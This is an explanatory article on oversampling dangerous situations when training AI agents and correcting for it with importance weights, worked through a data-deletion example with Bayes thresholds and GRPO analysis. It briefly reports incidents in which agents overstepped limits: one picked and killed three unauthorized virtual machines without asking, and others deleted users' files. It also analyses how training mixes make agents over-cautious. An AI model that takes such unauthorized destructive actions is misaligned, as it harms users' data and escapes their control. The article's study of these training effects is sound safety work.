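# Oversampling dangerous situations in agent training, and correcting for it with importance weights

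## Why rare dangers are missing from ordinary agent training

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and most of their real work is harmless. Training that matched this work would contain very few hazards, so agents would get little practice at handling them. Developers therefore oversample dangerous situations, which means including more of them in training than the agent will meet in use. As a result, the agent learns from a more dangerous mix of situations than real work contains. The standard correction is to use importance weights, which are numbers that scale down the effect of each over-represented situation on learning.

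### Agents, episodes and rewards

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is usually defined as a language model that uses a set of tools in a loop, as in *AutoSpec* (2026), a paper on safety rules for agents. The model first receives the user's instruction and a description of each tool. At each step, it picks one tool and an input for it, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The tool runs and its output goes back to the model, which then picks again. One run from instruction to finish is an *episode*. Everything the agent has seen and done up to a given step is its *history*.

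The *policy* is the rule that turns a history into an action. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model, whose parameters θ determine the probability π_θ(a | h) of each action a after each history h. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the agent's behavior a numerical score, the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts θ to increase the average reward. The score may come from an automatic check or from another model. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used a second language model to score safety and helpfulness separately.

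Agents with access to a file system can destroy data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes a case in which a user had authorized the agent to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers on a remote server). When the agent could not find those names where it looked, it picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them, and later admitted that uncommitted work on one of them might be lost. The Decoder reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 had also deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases, which OpenAI called extremely rare.

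Suppose an agent is asked to delete old data. Deleting earns a reward of 1 if the data is disposable and −100 if it is live, meaning that somebody still depends on it. The agent can instead pause and ask the user, which earns 0.8 in either case because the job gets done but the user is interrupted. The data is live in 0.1% of these tasks in real use, but in 10% of them in the developer's training environments.

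Those last two figures belong to different distributions. The *deployment distribution* is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use, here 99.9% disposable and 0.1% live. The *training mix* is how often each kind occurs in training, here 90% and 10%. A *stratum* is a class of scenarios whose share of the training mix the developer sets separately, so the example has two strata. *Oversampling* means giving a stratum a larger share of the training mix than it has in deployment. Here, the live-data stratum's share is 100 times as large in training as in deployment.

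The 0.1% is made up, but it isn't far from measured rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 past coding tasks from the company's own staff with two models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 0.063% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Dangerous situations are probably more common than misbehaviour, since an agent that handles a hazard well raises no flag. In workplace tests that OpenAI made deliberately adversarial, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 8.0% of cases with instructions about when to seek approval and 18.8% without them. The two sets of figures measure different things, but they give a rough sense of how much a hand-picked set of hazards differs from ordinary work.

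### What a batch of ordinary tasks contains

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, improve the policy by following this expression:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, G_t\Big]$$

J is the average reward per episode, and G_t is the reward the agent collects from step t to the end. ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make action a_t more likely after history h_t. Multiplying it by G_t makes actions more likely when high reward followed them and less likely when losses did. In practice, trainers first subtract a reference level from G_t, such as the average reward, so that a reward below that level also makes the action less likely.

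The 𝔼 stands for an average over all the episodes the agent could have, each counted as often as it occurs. Nobody can compute that average, so trainers average over a batch of episodes instead. If tasks arrive at the deployment rate, the chance that a batch of 500 contains no live data is 0.999^500, about 61%. In such a batch the sum has no term for a history in which the data was live, so the update carries no information about what to do there. The update may even make the agent more likely to delete live data, because one network handles every history and 500 rewarded deletions can raise the odds of deletion generally.

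Batches must be very large to include rare events reliably. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) compares its method with an ordinary one on events with a probability of 0.001. The ordinary method needed 2,300 time steps for each step of the paper's method to have about a 90% chance of seeing the event at least once. Covering every kind of hazard takes even more data. If the 0.1% splits evenly into ten kinds of live data, each of which calls for its own response, a batch of 500 has a 95% chance of missing any given kind.

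Batches that do contain a live case bring a different trouble, because the loss is so large. At the deployment rate, deleting without asking is worth 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.899 on average, which beats the 0.8 for asking by 0.099. Suppose the agent deletes in all 500 episodes of a batch and the trainer works out the same comparison from that batch alone:

| Live cases among 500 | How often this happens | Average reward for deleting | Margin over asking |
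|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 1.000 | +0.200 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.798 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.596 | −0.204 |
| 3 or more | 1% | 0.394 or less | −0.406 or worse |

The true margin in favor of deletion is 0.099, and every batch of this size misses it by at least 0.101. Most batches make deletion look about twice as good as it is, the next most common result is a tie, and one batch in eleven makes deletion look like a serious mistake. The reward for a single deletion has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so reducing the standard error to a third of the margin takes about 9,400 episodes, or nineteen batches, for one decision in one kind of task.

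Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, prove a more general result. They divide training samples into ordinary ones, whose gradients average out to zero, and critical ones, which alone contribute to the expected gradient. They compare the usual batch average with one that sets every ordinary sample to zero. Both have the correct expected value. But if a sample's gradient is about as large whether or not the sample is critical, the usual estimate has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the other, where ρ is the share of critical samples. At ρ = 0.001, that is a factor of a thousand. Liu and Feng defend the assumption for the start of training, when a network's parameters are random and every gradient is mostly noise. It fits the deletion example badly, since nearly all the noise there comes from the one loss in a thousand, and a language-model agent does not start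 from random parameters. The factor of a thousand therefore shows that rarity can greatly increase variance, but it is not a good estimate of the increase for agents.

The difficulty seems particular to learning from gradients. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet and André (2021) found that policy gradients struggled when significant events were rare. Rarity did not affect an evolution strategy, which tries out whole altered policies and favours the ones that score well. The significant event in their study was a single reward per episode rather than a disaster, so the result applies only loosely to deletion.

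Training at natural rates is slow, but the batch average has the correct mean, so the errors in the table cancel over enough batches. Frank and colleagues' larger test simulated a telecommunications network linking ten cities, with link failures as the rare event. The ordinary method gave noisy estimates for a long time, but on longer runs it settled on the same value as their method. A developer with unlimited episodes could therefore keep the natural rates, but episodes cost money. Each one in that test simulated ten years of traffic, with a routing calculation for every day, and an agent's episode can involve many model calls and tool runs.

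When dangerous situations make up 10% of the training mix, a batch of 500 contains about 50 of them, and nearly every batch has at least one. At the deployment rate, the developer would need about 100 batches to collect as many. However, training on the 10% mix may teach the agent to act as if danger were common, which is called over-caution.

How a developer defines the stratum also matters. Liu and Feng point out that a training set made up only of crashes would be inadequate for a self-driving car, because estimating the gradient requires near-misses, where the car avoided a collision, as well as crashes. For deletion, the stratum should therefore be "requests where the data is live", not "episodes where the agent destroyed live data". Under the second definition, the agent would see the loss of 100 but not the 0.8 it could have earned by asking.

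### Changing the environment or changing the actions

A stratum of that kind is defined by the situation the agent faces, not by what the agent does about it. Sampling by situation is easy to confuse with an older and better-known reinforcement learning technique that also changes the data, making the agent try actions it would not normally choose. Writing out the probability of a whole episode shows the difference.

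$$P(\text{episode}) = p(x)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here x is the starting situation, including whether the data is live, and o_{t+1} is what the tool returns after action a_t. The π factors belong to the agent, and the p factors belong to the environment. Oversampling changes p(x), while making the agent explore changes π.

In their 2016 workshop paper *Off-Environment RL with Rare Events*, Ciosek and Whiteson distinguish *off-policy* from *off-environment* learning. In off-policy learning, the trainer learns about one policy from data that another policy generated. In *S-REINFORCE* (2023), for example, a different policy collects the samples, and a ratio of probabilities corrects for the difference. In off-environment learning, the trainer learns about one environment from data that another environment generated. Ciosek and Whiteson give the example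 of a helicopter. Nobody can create a dangerous gust on demand during a real flight, but a programmer can do so in a simulator without changing the pilot program's policy.

In the deletion example, exploration cannot put live data in a folder of expired logs, because the data stays disposable whatever the agent does. Oversampling alone does not guarantee that the agent experiences the harm either, because an agent that always asks will earn 0.8 in all fifty live cases of an oversampled batch and never incur the loss of 100. Developers may need to change both the mix of situations and how the agent explores, and each change needs its own correction.

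Both the environment and the agent can contribute to a real incident. In the virtual machine case, the environment lacked the names and the agent supplied three substitutes. Frank and colleagues assume that their rare events happen independently of what the agent does, which is reasonable for a broken cable or a gust of wind. For a software agent, the assumption is reasonable for the starting situation but doubtful for hazards the agent causes several steps later.

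### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes from rare-event simulation in statistics. Engineers wanted to estimate the probability that a queue overflows or a communication system fails, but simulations took too long to produce a failure by chance. They altered the probabilities in the simulation to make failures common, then reweighted the results to recover the true figure. Frank and colleagues brought this method to reinforcement learning, using simulators in which only the rate of the rare event could be adjusted. In a telecommunications network whose true failure rate they put at about 0.9% a day, their algorithm ended up sampling failures at 15.5%. Ciosek and Whiteson extended the method to policy gradients, first at a workshop and then in *OFFER* (2017), without requiring the developer to know beforehand which rare conditions matter. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with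 Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021), by Xu, Huang and colleagues, uses it to measure how often a finished policy fails. *FIRE* (2022) raises the rate of server failures while a policy learns where to place computing services and their backups.

Developers of language-model agents now also build hazards into training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during a task. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI therefore had a second model play the user during reinforcement learning and make conflicting edits, and it rewarded the agent for leaving those edits in place. The system card does not report what share of training episodes included such a user (the training mix for this hazard) or how often real users change files while an agent is working (the deployment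 distribution).

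## When a changed training mix changes what the agent does

Oversampling dangerous situations in training can make an agent too cautious when its history leaves it uncertain whether the current situation is dangerous. The agent then has to rely on how often such situations turned out to be dangerous in training, so the training mix can change which action is best. The mix does not change the best action when the history settles whether the situation is dangerous.

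Danger is *visible* when the agent can tell from its observations so far whether a situation is dangerous, and *ambiguous* when those observations leave it uncertain. A folder that the agent has confirmed to be unused therefore counts as visible danger, even though it is safe. The *base rate of danger* is the share of situations that are dangerous, before considering any evidence about a particular situation.

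*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about curricula, which are training schedules that choose environments according to what the agent most needs to practice. Its example is a self-driving car on roads that may be icy. Ice is rare and hard to spot in advance, so a sensible curriculum includes many icy roads. The car may then drive slowly in fair weather, because roads that looked dry were often icy in training. If ice were always visible on camera, the car could slow down only for ice, however many icy roads it had trained on.

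Jiang and colleagues point out that curricula over an agent's goals do not cause this problem, because the agent observes its goal. The same goes for a user's instructions. A developer can train on ten times as many deletion requests as real users make without changing the best response to a request for a report, because the request is in the agent's history.

### Deriving the claim from Bayes' rule

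As before, x is the situation and h is the agent's history so far. Let V(π | h, x) be the average reward for following policy π from history h onwards if the situation is x. This number doesn't depend on how often x occurs.

The agent knows h but not x, so the value of a policy in deployment is an average over the situations that could have produced h:

$$V_{\text{dep}}(\pi \mid h) = \sum_x P_{\text{dep}}(x \mid h)\, V(\pi \mid h, x)$$

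Bayes' rule gives the weights in that average:

$$P_{\text{dep}}(x \mid h) = \frac{P_{\text{dep}}(x)\, P(h \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} P_{\text{dep}}(x')\, P(h \mid x')}$$

P_dep(x) is the deployment distribution, and P(h | x) is the probability of seeing history h in situation x. The history includes the agent's own actions, but the agent chooses those from the history alone, so they contribute the same factor for every x and cancel. The denominator is the same for every policy, so it has no effect on which policy is best. That leaves

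$$V_{\text{dep}}(\pi \mid h) \propto \sum_x P_{\text{dep}}(x)\, P(h \mid x)\, V(\pi \mid h, x)$$

Oversampling replaces P_dep(x) with the training mix P_train(x) and leaves the other two factors alone.

If the history is possible in only one situation, x\*, every other term in the sum is zero. Switching from P_dep(x\*) to P_train(x\*) then multiplies the value of every policy by the same factor, so the best policy stays the best, even if the history is unlikely in x\*. The argument does need P_train(x\*) to be above zero. Jiang and colleagues call this requirement shared support, meaning that the training mix must include every situation that can occur in deployment.

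If the agent's history is possible in two or more situations, their relative weights depend on the training mix, so changing the mix may change which policy is best. The best policy stays the same if one policy is best in all the remaining situations, or if the weights shift too little to matter. The mix also doesn't matter when the history determines every fact that affects the reward, even if it leaves other facts open. For example, an agent that knows the data is live does not need to know who owns it.

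Jiang and colleagues derive this for a curriculum that adapts to the agent, once both have settled. A fixed training mix is a simpler case of the same argument. In his later thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), Jiang traces the harm to shifting properties that the agent cannot yet fully determine. What the agent can determine may change during an episode, for example when a danger is ambiguous at the first step but visible by the third.

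### The thresholds in the deletion example

Let p be the probability that the data is live, given everything the agent has seen. Deleting earns (1 − p) − 100p = 1 − 101p on average, and asking earns 0.8. Deleting is better when p is below 0.2/101, which is about 0.198%.

With no evidence either way, p equals the base rate. In deployment the base rate is 0.1%, so the best policy is to delete, which earns 0.899 on average. In the training mix it is 10%, and deleting would average −9.1, so the best policy is to ask. An agent that learned to ask in training will keep asking in deployment and earn 0.8 per task, which is 0.099 less than it would earn by deleting.

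Usually the agent has some evidence. The *likelihood ratio* L is the probability of the evidence if the data is live, divided by its probability if the data is disposable. Bayes' rule says that the odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by L. The threshold of 0.198% corresponds to odds of 1 to 504. The deployment odds are 1 to 999, so the deployment-optimal agent asks when L exceeds 999/504, about 1.98. The training odds are 1 to 9, so the agent trained on the mix asks when L exceeds 9/504, about 0.018. The two agents act differently only when L is between those values. The likelihood ratios below are invented:

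| What the agent has seen | L | Chance the data is live, deployment | Chance the data is live, training mix | Best for deployment | Best for the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A running service reads the data | infinite | 100% | 100% | ask | ask |
| Files changed last week | 20 | 2.0% | 69% | ask | ask |
| Nothing either way | 1 | 0.1% | 10% | delete | ask |
| No reads for 90 days | 0.05 | 0.005% | 0.55% | delete | ask |
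| No reads for 90 days, and a note that the project has closed | 0.005 | 0.0005% | 0.06% | delete | delete |
| A complete list of who uses the data, with nobody on it | 0 | 0% | 0% | delete | delete |

Mildly reassuring evidence makes the loss larger. Suppose the agent can check whether anyone has read the data in 90 days without losing any reward, and that 80% of disposable data sets and 4% of live ones have gone unread. The deployment-optimal agent deletes unread data and asks about the rest, which raises its average reward from 0.899 to 0.956. The agent trained on the mix asks whether or not the data has been read, so it still earns 0.8, and its loss grows from 0.099 to 0.156 per task.

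The closer the deployment rate is to the threshold, the less oversampling it takes to flip a decision. In one of Jiang and colleagues' test games, the agent eats an apple or a banana without knowing which one is correct. The reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana, so the apple is the better choice only if it is correct more than 10/13 of the time, about 77%. If the apple is correct 70% of the time in deployment, raising that to 78% in training reverses the best choice. If it is correct 30% of the time, the rate would have to more than double. In the deletion example, the base rate only has to go from 0.1% to 0.2%, so almost any amount of oversampling worth doing would flip the decision the agent makes without evidence.

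Some decision rules respond to a wrong base rate less abruptly. Thompson sampling, a rule for repeated choices with uncertain payoffs, draws one guess about the situation in proportion to its probability and acts as if the guess were true. With no evidence, a Thompson sampler using the training odds would ask in 10% of deletion tasks instead of all of them. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved that the reward this rule loses by starting from the wrong probabilities is at most

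$$2H^2 \cdot \varepsilon \cdot B$$

H is the number of decisions, ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event, and B is the largest possible gap between the average payoffs of the best and worst actions. For a single deletion, ε is 0.099 and B is 100.8, so the bound is about 20. The rule's actual loss is about 0.01, so the bound is too loose to be useful here. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that no bound of this kind covers every decision rule, since some rules change their choice after a tiny change in the prior. An agent that maximizes reward does this near its threshold, where it deletes at 0.19% and asks at 0.20%.

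Over a long series of decisions, evidence eventually outweighs a wrong prior, as long as the prior gave the truth some probability. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that many practical tasks are too short for this to help, and a deletion is about as short as a task can be.

### Whether the agent can use its whole history

The derivation optimizes the policy separately for each history. Jiang and colleagues rely on this to prove that their own correction algorithm, SAMPLR, gives optimal behavior at deployment frequencies. But an agent that cannot tell two histories apart has to act the same way in both.

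Suppose an early tool call listed a service that reads the data, and the software running the agent has since dropped that output from the model's input to save space. Without the output that had settled whether the action was dangerous, the danger is ambiguous again and the decision depends on the base rate. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, likewise note that networks with too little memory cannot retain what they need to act optimally.

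Even with the full history, the agent may not know what its observations mean. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) showed that a fully observed task effectively becomes a partially observed one when an agent trains on a limited set of conditions and then faces new ones. For example, an engineer may recognize the danger from a "prod" tag on a folder, but an agent that has met few naming conventions may not know what the tag means. The danger is then ambiguous to the agent, and its response to the tag will depend partly on the training mix.

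### Whether training finds the best action

The thresholds of 1.98 and 0.018 assume that training finds the best action for every history. The best evidence that it does comes from small problems. Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, on ten prediction tasks and four simple choice tasks of 20 steps each. They drew the details of each task from a known distribution, so they could calculate the ideal behavior. The trained networks acted almost exactly like the ideal agent for that distribution, which means they had learned its base rates.

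The closest test on language models comes from Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, who trained small models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. In some games, however, the rule has secretly changed, so that the key never works and another tool does. If a rule changes with probability ν, then after k failures the probability that it has changed is

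$$\frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

On the last attempt, switching tools is better once the probability that the rule has changed exceeds about 44%. After one failure, that probability is 21% if the rule changes 5% of the time and 68% if it changes 30% of the time. The same failure therefore makes switching the better choice at the 30% base rate but not at the 5% base rate.

Before reinforcement learning, the models hedged. After one failure, they chose the other tool with a probability of 22% under the 5% rule and 67% under the 30% rule. Reinforcement learning moved these figures to 10% and 84%, each toward the better choice for that rule. On new problems, it closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the original model and the best possible policy. The frequencies in the training data therefore shaped both the hedging and the later decisions.

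Larger, general-purpose models follow Bayes' rule less closely. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that language models generally broke the rule when they updated their beliefs on new evidence, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code. The study supplied the starting probabilities, so it tests whether models use evidence correctly. An agent that learned its base rate in training could also get that rate wrong. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), a model fine-tuned on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian model for a flight-recommendation task came close to Bayesian behavior, while one fine-tuned on the true answers did not. Both were trained with supervised learning, so the result is weak evidence about how close reinforcement learning would get.

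A real agent probably won't switch from deleting to asking at exactly L = 0.018. The direction of the effect is much safer to predict than its size, because predicting the direction only requires assuming that the agent asks more often when ambiguous situations have turned out badly more often.

### Changing the best policy and changing how fast training finds it

When the agent can see the danger, oversampling doesn't change which policy is best, but it can help training reach that policy sooner, which is the effect developers want. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) cites a classical theorem that, when the agent observes the full state, a single policy is best from every starting state. The distribution of starting states in training therefore doesn't change the best policy. It does affect the paper's bound on the number of training steps,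 through the distribution mismatch coefficient. This is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the best policy visits a state in the setting where the developer evaluates the policy and how often training starts there.

For one-step tasks in which the data is visibly live, the coefficient is 1/0.001 = 1,000 at natural rates and 1/0.1 = 10 with the training mix. The bound on training steps for one of Agarwal and colleagues' algorithms grows with the square of the coefficient, so it falls by a factor of 10,000. This is an upper bound, so the real saving could be much smaller, but they also prove that simple gradient methods cannot avoid some dependence on the coefficient. If the developer judges the agent on its average over all deployment tasks, the coefficient is 1 at natural rates and 1.11 with the mix, so the mix no longer helps. Their step counts also assume exact gradients,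 so they leave out the sampling noise that makes rare events so hard to learn from.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured what happens when training stops too early. Their algorithm has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all earn the same reward. In games where the original model seldom switched tools at the right time, training runs tended to learn the skill completely or not at all. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none of the nine tested rules, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some of them. When the correct switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions in the training data, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning then made the switch even rarer, because it kept rewarding the familiar tool.

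The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt made the switch and won. The odds of success were even when this number was about 35. With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that no run had learned before.

A similar count shows how oversampling helps in the deletion example. Suppose an untrained agent asks in 5% of its attempts when the data is visibly live, and the trainer runs 10,000 groups of eight attempts. A group with live data is useful if at least one attempt asks, which has a 34% chance of happening. At natural rates, about 10 groups have live data and about 3 of them are useful. With the 10% mix, 1,000 groups have live data and about 340 are useful. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say the figure of 35 is specific to the puzzles, so it can't serve as a target for a real agent. But a run with only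 3 useful groups could easily end with the agent deleting data that it can see is live, even though the best policy for the natural rates would never do so.

### Shared network parameters

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish complete policy classes, which can represent any policy, from restricted ones, which may not contain the best policy. With a complete class, training can adjust the action in each state separately. With a restricted class, training can at most find the best policy in the class, which may be a compromise between situations. The training mix then influences the compromise, because errors in common situations affect the average more than errors in rare ones.

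For example, suppose a network cannot learn to read the list of services that use a folder, so it has to treat folders with live data and folders with disposable data alike. Its best policy is to always delete at natural rates, and to always ask under the training mix. The danger counts as visible because the list is in the history, yet the mix still changes what the agent does.

A large language model is much less limited than that, but it still uses the same parameters for all its decisions. In the puzzle experiments, learning to switch tools on some rules spread to the others. In one run, the probability of switching on one of the rules rose by 93 percentage points even though the model never tried the alternative tool for that rule during training. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suspect that all the rules use one shared mechanism, although they did not look inside the models. The spread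 was helpful in their puzzles, but a habit of asking could spread in the same way from ambiguous cases, where it suits the training mix, to visibly safe cases, where it suits neither distribution, though they did not test for this.

### Situations and rewards that differ from deployment

Shared support must hold for every situation that could affect the reward, which makes it harder to satisfy than it sounds. If all the live data in training sits in databases, the derivation gives no guarantee about live log files. The agent has never received a penalty for deleting them, and reweighting the existing samples cannot supply the missing ones.

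Staged hazards may also look different from real ones. The derivation assumes that oversampling changes how often each situation x occurs but not P(h | x), the distribution of evidence h in that situation. Suppose a developer writes a hundred environments with live data and puts "prod" in every folder name. The agent may learn that a folder without "prod" in its name is safe to delete, and then delete a live one in deployment. Changing the proportions of live and disposable data would not fix this, because every live folder in training would still have "prod" in its name.

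The rewards must also be the same in training as in deployment. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 in deployment, but the training grader gives it 0.95. The threshold for deleting then falls from 0.198% to 0.05/101, or about 0.05%. Even if live data made up only 0.1% of training tasks, the agent would learn to ask when it had no evidence about whether the data was live. A developer who finds an agent too cautious therefore has to check the grader as well as the mix.

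### Actions that buy information

So far the agent has chosen between deleting and asking based on the evidence it already has. Real agents can often get more evidence, for instance with a dry run, which reports what a command would do without doing it. Jiang and colleagues include such cases in their analysis and note that uncertainty may remain simply because reducing it would take too many resources.

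Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a formula for when a question is worth asking, and it works for a dry run too. If b is the agent's current set of probabilities, V(b) is the average reward for the best immediate action, and V_post(b, q) is the average reward for the best action after seeing the answer to q, then

$$\text{VoI}(q) = V_{\text{post}}(b, q) - V(b)$$

The agent should pay for q if its value exceeds its cost.

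Suppose a dry run reveals for certain whether the data is live, after which the agent deletes disposable data and asks about live data. At the deployment rate, this earns 0.9998 before costs, against 0.899 for deleting at once, so the dry run is worth 0.1008. With the training mix, it earns 0.98 against 0.8 for asking at once, so it is worth 0.18. The two agents therefore behave as follows when they have no other evidence:

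| Cost of the dry run | Best for deployment | Best for the mix | Loss per deployment task for the agent trained on the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1008 | dry run | dry run | 0 |
| 0.1008 to 0.18 | delete | dry run | the cost minus 0.1008 |
| Above 0.18 | delete | ask | 0.099 |

A dry run with a small penalty removes the disagreement in this case because it makes ambiguous danger visible. When the data has gone unread for 90 days, the agents still disagree, but the disagreement matters less. The deployment-optimal agent deletes at once, while the agent trained on the mix does a dry run first. If the penalty for a dry run is 0.05, the loss in such a case is about 0.045, compared with 0.195 if the only alternative to deleting is to ask.

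Training may not reach this behavior, though. An agent that learns early to ask immediately never sees the result of a dry run, so it doesn't practice acting on one. It can stay stuck at 0.8 even though a different policy would do better in both the training mix and deployment.

Dong and colleagues apply the formula while the agent is working, without any training. The language model outputs probabilities and predicts the user's possible answers, and the agent then asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the burden of asking. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, across tasks that included medical diagnosis and online shopping, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The formula uses the model's probabilities without correcting them. If they reflect the base rate of danger in an oversampled training mix, the agent will do dry runs that are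 not worthwhile in deployment.

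## Oversampling as a hidden price on harm

Training on the 10% mix produces the same choices as training at deployment rates with a far larger penalty for destroying live data. The resulting agent's choices therefore fit two interpretations: it treats live data as common, or it treats live data as rare but extremely harmful to destroy. Under the second interpretation, a developer who picks a training mix also picks how heavily to penalize harm, perhaps without noticing.

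### Converting the mix into a price

Let V(π | x) be the average reward for policy π when the situation is x. Training on the mix without any correction maximizes

$$\sum_x P_{\text{train}}(x)\,V(\pi \mid x) = \sum_x P_{\text{dep}}(x)\left[\frac{P_{\text{train}}(x)}{P_{\text{dep}}(x)}\,V(\pi \mid x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average reward at deployment frequencies, with every reward in situation x multiplied by the fraction in the brackets. That fraction is the stratum's *enrichment*, its share of the training mix divided by its share of deployment. Enrichment is 0.1/0.001 = 100 for live data and 0.9/0.999, about 0.9, for disposable data. Dividing all the rewards by the same number doesn't change which policy is best, so only the ratio of the two enrichments, 111, matters.

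| | Data disposable | Data live, stated reward | Data live, effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1 | −100 | −11,100 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 88.8 |

The gap between asking and wrongly deleting grows from 100.8 to about 11,200. The effective reward of 88.8 for asking has no influence by itself. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every reward for the same prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward in a situation the agent cannot see also leaves it unchanged, because the agent's policy doesn't affect how often that situation occurs. Subtracting 88 from both live-data rewards gives 0.8 for asking and about −11,200 for deleting. Training on the mix is therefore equivalent to training at deployment frequencies with a loss of about 11,200 for a wrong deletion instead of 100.

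The two procedures have the same best policy, but training at deployment frequencies would be much noisier. One task in a thousand would carry the loss of 11,200, whereas one task in ten carries the loss of 100 on the mix.

### The same result in classification

Statisticians knew this equivalence long before anyone trained language-model agents. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) studied classifiers whose mistakes have unequal costs. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent payment costs much more than refusing a legitimate one. Elkan gave a formula for changing the proportion of each class in the training set to produce a classifier that accounts for these costs, and he credited a special case to a 1984 book by Breiman and colleagues.

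Suppose a learning algorithm predicts the rare class whenever its probability exceeds p₀, and the user wants that threshold to be p\* instead. Elkan proved that the user should multiply the number of common examples by

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\cdot\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

For deletion, live data is the rare class and disposable data is the common one. The stated rewards give p₀ = 0.2/101, or 1 in 505. The mix cuts disposable tasks by a factor of 111 relative to live ones, so the formula gives a p\* of about 1 in 56,000. In deployment, the agent will ask whenever the true chance that the data is live is above p\*.

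The theorem assumes that resampling changes only the number of examples in each class, so it doesn't cover staged hazards that look different from real ones. If a learner accepts weights, weighting the examples has the same effect as duplicating or discarding them.

Elkan nevertheless advised against changing the proportions, arguing that the balance of classes has little effect on what standard Bayesian classifiers and decision trees learn. He recommended training on the data as given, estimating probabilities, and applying the costs when making decisions. This advice is hard to follow for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, because the agent outputs actions and not a probability that the data is live. The costs have to be applied during training, through either the rewards or the mix of situations.

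### When the reward cannot express the harm

A developer may have a good reason to penalize harm through the mix of training situations instead of the reward. Many training runs for language models use an automatic checker that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, the setting that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyzes. Other runs allow finer grades within a fixed range. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving planner with a reward that falls to zero when the car collides or leaves the drivable area. A range like that has no room for a penalty a hundred times as large as the reward for an ordinary success.

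Suppose destroying live data earns 0, the lowest score available, while the other rewards stay at 1 and 0.8. Asking then earns only 0.8 more than wrongly deleting, instead of 100.8 more, and deleting has a higher expected reward than asking whenever the chance that the data is live is below 20%. If training situations occurred at their deployment frequencies, the agent would learn to delete a folder whose files changed last week, which in the earlier example has a 2% chance of being live.

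On the 10% mix, the gap of 0.8 becomes 0.8 × 111 = 88.8, close to the 100.8 that the developer wanted. The agent asks once the evidence favors live data by a factor of 2.25, compared with an ideal of 1.98. A mix with 11.2% live data would match the ideal. Under this reward, the uncorrected mix trains an almost ideal agent, and importance weights would undo that by restoring the 20% threshold. Whether to correct for oversampling therefore depends on whether the reward already penalizes harm as much as the developer wants.

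The choice of algorithm can also remove the price on harm from the reward. Like the algorithm in the puzzle experiments, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is commonly used to train language models, subtracts the average reward for a group of attempts from each attempt's reward. It then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* shows that a multiplier shared by all attempts at one prompt cancels, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

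Suppose that in the deletion task, four of eight attempts delete and four ask. If the data is live, deleting earns −100 and asking earns 0.8, which GRPO turns into −1 and +1. If the data is disposable, deleting earns 1 and asking earns 0.8, which become +1 and −1. GRPO therefore penalizes destroying live data exactly as much as asking an unnecessary question, and it would still do so if the loss were 11,200 instead of 100.

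When the agent has no evidence about the data, training then pushes it toward the action that suits the more common kind of task. With 10% live data, that action is deletion. The agent learns to ask only when live data is more likely than not at training frequencies, so p₀ in Elkan's formula is 50%. By that formula, a developer who wants a threshold of 1 in 505 should make 33.5% of training tasks live. An agent trained with GRPO on the 10% mix would therefore be too bold rather than too cautious.

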